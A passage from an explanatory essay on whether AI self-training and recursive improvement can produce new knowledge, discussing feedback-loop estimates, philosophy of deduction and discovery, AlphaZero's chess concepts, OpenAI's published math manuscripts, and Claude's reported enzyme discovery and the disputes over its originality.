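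Davidson and Reed could both be partly right, because experience can be limited by the hours of practice available or by how long results take to arrive. If a skill takes 2,000 hours of varied practice, 1,000 copies of an agent could each practise for two hours and pool what they learned. Copies help much less if the skill is judging which projects will succeed and each project takes two years. Better algorithms could extract more from each outcome, but they wouldn't make the outcomes arrive sooner.

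The evidence so far supports only limited transfer between fields. SoftwareGym's model applied skills from invented programs to real ones, but both were desktop software. One founder told Barber and Denain that skills from mathematics tasks don't transfer as well to other work. Neither piece of evidence involves the more efficient algorithm that Davidson expects, so they do little to settle the dispute.

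### What developers spend on data

AI companies already spend billions of dollars a year on outside data, according to Transformer. Anthropic discussed spending more than $1 billion on training environments over the year from September 2025, according to a news report that Barber and Denain cite. In Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, the host says that annualised revenue at Mercor, which supplies expert-made training data, rose from $1 billion to $2 billion in about four months.

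These sums are still small compared with spending on computing. Barber and Denain cite a projection of $19 billion for OpenAI's research computing in 2026. Some of that also pays for data, because models use computing power to generate and check it. Transformer reports guesses that this share is around 20%, which for OpenAI would be almost $4 billion.

### How strong the feedback loop is

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating without more researchers or computing power. For that to happen, better AI must speed up research enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding further improvements. Their condition is

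(return to research) × (gain in research effort per unit of capability) × (gain in capability from better algorithms) > 1

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. From past trends, they estimate the first term at about 1 and the last at about 6.5. The middle term must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra point on the index would have to raise research productivity by about 15%.

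To estimate the actual figure, they compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. At the start of that period, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain from using Claude. Spread over 16 points, that is

4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09

or 9% a point. Reaching 15% would have required a gain of more than ninefold. Cunningham and colleagues think that even the fourfold figure is probably too high, because it relies on staff judging their own productivity. But 9% is an average over the whole period, and they believe that the effect has been growing, so they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration soon.

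The calculation does not settle whether data will be a bottleneck. A shortage could weaken the last term, because better algorithms would add less capability without suitable data. Cunningham and colleagues cite one researcher who argues that most progress in algorithms is really progress in data, and others who argue that better algorithms mostly get more out of existing data. They also note that more capable AI can earn more money, which pays for more data.

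They think acceleration is more likely in tasks that are easy to check, such as programming and mathematics, than across the whole economy. AI could then quickly get better at making training code more efficient but improve slowly at work that lacks good data. That would match what Davidson expects for software and what Reed expects for much other work.

Even a loop that exceeds the threshold can be slow, so *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) includes the delay between an improvement in AI and the resulting gain in research productivity. Suppose each improvement leads to another that is 1.2 times as large. After a year, improvements would be about nine times as large as the first if each step takes a month, but only 1.44 times if each takes six months. A loop that waits for laboratory results or long user projects would be closer to the slower case.

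## Whether self-training can produce new knowledge

Experiments can reveal facts that no text contains, but they take time. If self-training could produce new knowledge without experiments, a general system's progress would depend mainly on its computing power. Whether this is possible depends on the kind of knowledge.

| What is new | Example | How to tell that it is sound |
|---|---|---|
| A consequence that nobody had drawn | A proof of an open conjecture | Check each step |
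| A fact that nobody had observed | The melting point of a new alloy | Measure it |
| A concept that nobody had | The idea of a prime number, when someone first had it | See whether it helps to solve problems |
| A skill that nobody had | Better chess than any human can play | Look at the results |

Whether a result counts as new also depends on who it is new to. In *The Creative Mind* (1990), the philosopher and cognitive scientist Margaret Boden distinguishes ideas new to the person who has them from ideas nobody has had before. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager wrote that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that the model had found the solutions in existing papers. They were new only to the mathematician who kept the list of problems and had missed those papers.

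### Consequences that nobody had drawn

In Plato's *Meno*, Meno asks Socrates how anyone can search for something they don't know, since they wouldn't recognise it if they found it. Socrates replies that learning is recollection, and tries to demonstrate this with an enslaved boy who has never studied geometry. Socrates draws a square with sides of two feet and asks how long the sides of a square with twice the area would be. The boy says four feet, then sees that this gives an area of 16 instead of 8. He tries three feet, which gives 9, and admits that he doesn't know. Socrates then draws the diagonal of the original square, and the boy agrees that a square built on it has the right area.

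The boy could check answers, which addresses Meno's worry about recognition, because someone who knows what a solution must satisfy can recognise one. A proof checker lets a model check its answers in the same way. But the boy could not find the solution without help. Socrates claims that he only asked questions, yet he supplied the diagonal, which would count as an outside input in a self-training experiment.

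Some philosophers have doubted that deduction gives us anything new at all. In the 1950s, Yehoshua Bar-Hillel and Rudolf Carnap defined the information in a statement A as

inf(A) = log₂ (1/p(A))

where p(A) is the probability of A, measured over all logically possible situations. If an argument is valid, the statement "if the premises are true, so is the conclusion" holds in every possible situation. Its probability is 1, so it contains no information. Yet someone who works out that 8,051 equals 83 × 97 has learned something. In *Logic, Language-Games and Information* (1973), the Finnish philosopher Jaakko Hintikka called this the scandal of deduction.

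Hintikka answers that some situations look possible only because nobody has yet found the contradiction in them. He describes situations in increasing detail by relating more individuals to one another, and a contradiction may appear only after more individuals are added. His "depth information" excludes every contradictory description from the start, whereas "surface information" excludes each one only when its contradiction appears.

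Suppose the premises of an argument leave eight descriptions possible, all equally likely, and the conclusion holds in six. The conclusion seems to add log₂(8/6), or about 0.42 bits, of information. Further work shows that the other two descriptions contradict themselves, so the conclusion follows from the premises. The reasoner has gained 0.42 bits of surface information and no depth information. No program can predict in general how much work such a discovery will take, because no program can decide every question in the logic of "all" and "some".

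Hintikka compared bringing in new individuals to drawing extra lines in a geometry proof, and Socrates's diagonal is just such a line.

Sebastian Sequoiah-Grayson objected in 2008 that this account covers too few arguments. Propositional logic, which deals only with words such as "and", "or", "not" and "if", introduces no individuals. Hintikka's measure therefore gives zero for every valid propositional argument, although some are very hard to check. An argument with 100 basic statements has 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) combinations of true and false, and no known method checks every propositional argument quickly.

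Marcello D'Agostino and Luciano Floridi proposed a different measure in 2009, based on how many temporary assumptions a reasoner must nest inside one another. For example, someone who knows "A or B", "if A then C" and "if B then C" can reach C by supposing A and then supposing B. Reasoning takes more work with each extra layer of nesting. Like epiplexity, this measure depends on how much work the reasoner can do.

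According to all these answers, a self-trained system that can check its steps could draw consequences nobody had drawn before. But they give no reason to expect those consequences to be important, because none of the measures distinguishes a deep theorem from a long, tedious calculation.

### Facts that nobody had observed

In *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), David Hume divided the objects of human inquiry into relations of ideas and matters of fact. Relations of ideas include arithmetic and geometry, and people can discover them "by the mere operation of thought". The opposite of a matter of fact is always conceivable, so only experience can show whether a matter of fact is true. In Hume's example, Adam could not have worked out from the clearness and fluidity of water that it would drown him.

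A system that trains itself without new data from outside can predict the melting point of a new alloy from recorded measurements and known laws, but it cannot find out whether the prediction is right.

Recorded facts can have consequences that nobody has noticed. In 1986, the information scientist Don Swanson found medical papers reporting that fish oil made blood less viscous, and others reporting unusually viscous blood in people with Raynaud's syndrome, a condition in which the fingers turn cold and numb. The two groups of researchers hardly cited each other. Swanson suggested that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's, and a small trial in 1989 found that it did for one form of the condition. A model could search for such links on a far larger scale, but finding out which ones hold would still take trials.

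Karl Popper's philosophy of science fits this division of labour. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934) and *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963), he argues that knowledge grows when people make bold guesses and then try to refute them. On this view, a guess may come from anywhere and is judged by how well it survives criticism, so a theory is no worse because a model produced it partly at random.

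Popper lists four ways to test a theory. Its consequences should agree with one another, observation should be able to contradict it, it should improve on existing theories, and its predictions should come true. A closed loop can attempt the first three tests but not the last. Consistency alone guarantees little. Zenil's closed loop stayed consistent with its own evidence but recovered almost none of the hidden rules.

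Popper said much less about where good guesses come from, and he denied that any logical method could produce them. But a system that guessed blindly would waste nearly all its experiments. Self-training could make a model better at choosing what to test, even though the test has to come from outside the model.

### New concepts and skills

A concept is neither true nor false, so a proof or measurement cannot establish it directly. Boden describes thought as moving through conceptual spaces, such as tonal music or Euclidean geometry, each with its own rules. A composer who writes another tonal piece explores the space of tonal music. Arnold Schoenberg changed that space by giving up the home key, and mathematicians changed geometry by dropping Euclid's axiom about parallel lines. Both changes made possible ideas that the old rules had excluded.

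This distinction seems to limit self-training, since a model that makes its likely answers more likely is at most exploring, but the limit depends on how the conceptual space is defined. In 2006, the computer scientist Geraint Wiggins showed that changing a conceptual space can itself count as exploring a larger space of rule sets. A program can easily try new rules, but it is hard to recognise the few changes worth keeping, and the old rules may be a poor guide. Self-training could therefore produce new concepts where it has some test of their usefulness, such as shorter proofs or more games won.

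Whether self-training can produce new skills is easier to judge. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Gilbert Ryle distinguished knowing how to do something from knowing that something is true, and argued that the first does not reduce to the second. AlphaZero gained a skill at chess that no human had, without producing a theory of chess. It is less clear whether language models gain new skills through self-training, partly because researchers disagree about how rarely a model must succeed at a task before training for its later skill to count as new.

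### Whether it is all rearrangement

The best argument that a self-trained system creates nothing also starts with Hume. He held that imagination only combines, rearranges, enlarges or shrinks what experience has provided, as when someone joins the ideas of gold and a mountain to imagine a golden mountain. A critic can make the same point about a language model more precisely by using the data processing inequality, which implies that nothing the model computes from its training text and random numbers adds information about the world.

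So if the model writes something both true and new, either the text already implied it or the model guessed correctly by chance. Without an outside check, the model cannot distinguish its correct guesses from its incorrect ones. The credit therefore belongs to the people who wrote the text or to whatever provided the check. Ada Lovelace made a similar point in 1843 when she wrote that Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a planned mechanical computer, had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything".

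A defender can accept every premise and still reject the conclusion, because the same reasoning would mean that no geometer who proved a theorem from Euclid's axioms ever discovered anything, since the axioms already imply all his theorems. "The text already implied it" covers both what a reader would see at once and what nobody could work out in a lifetime. Hume himself considered geometry genuine knowledge. He even admitted an exception to his rule about imagination, since he thought someone who had seen every shade of blue except one could probably picture the missing shade.

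Self-training can produce new knowledge by working out the consequences of what a system already knows, and it can produce concepts and skills that depend on doing so. It cannot supply unobserved facts, which have to come from outside the system. With a pretrained model, it is also hard to tell whether a result is original, because it may have come from a paper few people remember. Settling this takes evidence about the particular case.

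### Chess concepts that grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

AlphaZero avoids that difficulty because it never saw a human game, yet it rediscovered much of what people know about chess. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) could accurately predict many human chess concepts from the activity inside its network.

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that AlphaZero had and people lacked. The peer-reviewed version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, appeared in *PNAS* in March 2025.

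The researchers began with positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves, since the better version had probably learned something there that the other had not. Let zₜ⁺ be the network's internal activity after t moves of the continuation that AlphaZero's search chose, and zₜ⁻ the activity after t moves of one it rejected. The researchers represented a concept as a direction v in the space of such activity, using as few of the network's units as possible, with

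v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻ for every t

This means the concept is at least as strongly present throughout the chosen continuation as in the rejected one. They reversed the inequality for plans that aim to avoid something.

Most of the directions they found were useless or already familiar, so they applied two filters. To test whether a concept was teachable, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right moves in positions showing the concept, trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. To test for novelty, they compared 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games with as many from human games, and kept a concept only if the activity from AlphaZero's games described it better than the activity from human games. This removed 27.1% of the rest, so about 17 of every 1,000 candidates would pass both filters.

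The novelty filter is indirect. A concept that players understand but seldom get to use could also pass it.

The grandmasters Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave then tried to learn the surviving concepts. Each attempted four puzzles on each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's analysis of those puzzles, and then attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. Schut and colleagues report the scores but not which player earned each one. The last column is calculated from the percentages they report.

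| Grandmaster | Before studying | After studying | Extra puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 3 of 12 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 2 of 12 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 1 of 16 |

Together, the four players solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the concepts and 24 of 52 after. The second set of puzzles may have been easier. An answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move, so a player who learned to imitate AlphaZero's general style would also have improved. No comparison group practiced on unrelated positions to show how large that effect was. The researchers did make such a comparison with the neural networks, and those trained on a concept's positions learned it faster than those trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

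In one puzzle that illustrates what was new, AlphaZero moved a bishop forward to provoke a pawn move, then planned to retreat it to the square where the grandmaster had wanted to put it immediately. The unusual part was a later line in which AlphaZero gave up its queen for long-term advantages that depended on the provoked pawn, since players have long used bishops to provoke pawns. The grandmaster found none of AlphaZero's plans in four puzzles before studying this concept and two of four afterwards.

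Schut and colleagues suspect that AlphaZero differs from people mainly in when it applies familiar ideas. It gives less weight to the value of the pieces and more to space and activity than people do. In Boden's terms, AlphaZero explored the space that the rules of chess allow, but it may have changed the smaller space of principles that people use to play. The new ideas came from self-training, in which the rules determined the result of each game, and not from the people who chose what to look for in the network.

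### OpenAI's 722 mathematical manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company gave the model roughly 4,000 problems. Most results came from one fixed procedure and took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing. The manuscripts contain only the results OpenAI judged significant enough to publish, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

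OpenAI also released Lean versions of many of the proofs and plans to add more, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. The rest have no such check, and OpenAI acknowledges that some may contain errors. A company representative said about half the results appeared without full verification, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, which cites Retraction Watch. Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three papers because of a sign error and corrected 14 others.

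Some of the best-known claims also departed from the fixed procedure. One paper claims a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. A person edited this paper to make it easier to read. International Business Times reports that mathematicians have not confirmed the major claims and that the advisory group OpenAI consulted has not endorsed them.

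A complete Lean proof is strong evidence that the formal statement follows from the stated axioms. A reader still has to check that the formal statement matches the claim in the manuscript and that the proof relies on no unusual axioms. Lean also cannot check whether an idea is original.

In an earlier release, in August 2026, OpenAI published ten results by an internal version of its Astra model, each with a Lean proof. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* put the cost of finding all ten solutions at roughly $2,000. OpenAI had said that there had been no progress on the problems' main results for at least a decade. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. The proofs could be correct even if much of what seemed new in them came from other people. The mathematician Daniel Litt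 told Scientific American that "nothing in math is totally without precedent", though he was talking about a different test of AI mathematics.

The model's earlier work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, is more sharply disputed. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who were working on the problem, accused OpenAI of accessing their data and using their ideas. OpenAI denies this.

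Some of the new papers are also very hard to read. In the Information Age article, a mathematician says that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown one of them straight in the bin. Philosophers would disagree about whether a correct proof that nobody understands adds to knowledge. In *Objective Knowledge* (1972), Popper argues that a table of logarithms printed by a computer contains knowledge even if nobody ever reads it, so he would accept a checked but unreadable proof. In the *Meno*, Socrates says that a true opinion becomes knowledge only when someone works out the reason for it, so he would want a person to understand why the theorem is true.

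If the results hold up, they are conclusions that nobody had drawn before, and they required no new measurements. The model reached them by working on problems it was given, using what it had learned from human mathematics. This doesn't show that self-training produced them. OpenAI said in September that its model had solved more than 100 open problems in less than a month of training, but that doesn't show how much of the model's ability came from its own output. A model that works on a problem for three hours has already been trained and is searching for a solution. If OpenAI trained a later model on the checked proofs, comparing the two models on new problems could show what self-training had added.

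### An enzyme system in viruses

In *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system* (September 2026), Anthropic reports that its model Claude made an empirical discovery, a new enzyme system, "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

In *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system*, Goel (2026) describes a project that began with an instruction to search public databases for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. About 950 Claude agents examined more than 200,000 of these enzymes in 21 hours and narrowed some 3,500 candidate systems to 20. One, in viruses that infect bacteria, had a long series of evenly spaced DNA repeats next to the enzyme's gene and a second gene of unknown function. The pattern resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. Anthropic named the new system ART.

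Parts of the finding were already known. Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito* points out that a 2021 paper in the *Journal of Virology* had described the enzyme in one virus and the non-coding DNA beside it. Anthropic's claim concerns the repeats and their link to the two genes.

Anthropic's preprint, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* (Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues), reports that the session records show Claude recognising the repeats directly in the DNA sequence. It also reports signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. During infection, the repeats appear as separate pieces of RNA. Human scientists did all the laboratory work, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*.

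A group at the University of Copenhagen gives a different account of the discovery. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that the group had been sharing its research with Claude, and that an expert there said Anthropic's finding matched their work. The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал* identifies the expert as the computational biologist Mario Rodríguez Mestre. He says he first found the enzymes in 2022 and his group identified the associated RNA more than a year ago. The group used data from the same 2022 experiment that Anthropic says its AI found by itself. Mestre had uploaded drafts of his thesis and of a manuscript about the enzymes to Claude, and he fears Anthropic trained on them.

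Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART, that Claude had not trained on users' conversations, and that its molecular biology team had no access to them.

These accounts are partly compatible, since Mestre's group could have found the system first without publishing it, and Claude could have found it again independently. Independent rediscovery is plausible because the model's response to repeated DNA offers a way to spot the pattern without having read about it. But Mestre's drafts could still have influenced which candidates the model singled out as interesting. Running the same search with a version of Claude trained before he uploaded the drafts would be a better test.

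In neither account did self-training play a part in the discovery. People had already measured the DNA sequences and put them in public databases, and a trained model searched them for a pattern. If Mestre's suspicion is right, some of the insight also came from unpublished human work. Experiments provided the evidence that the repeats produce separate RNAs, and more experiments will be needed to find out what the system does for the virus.
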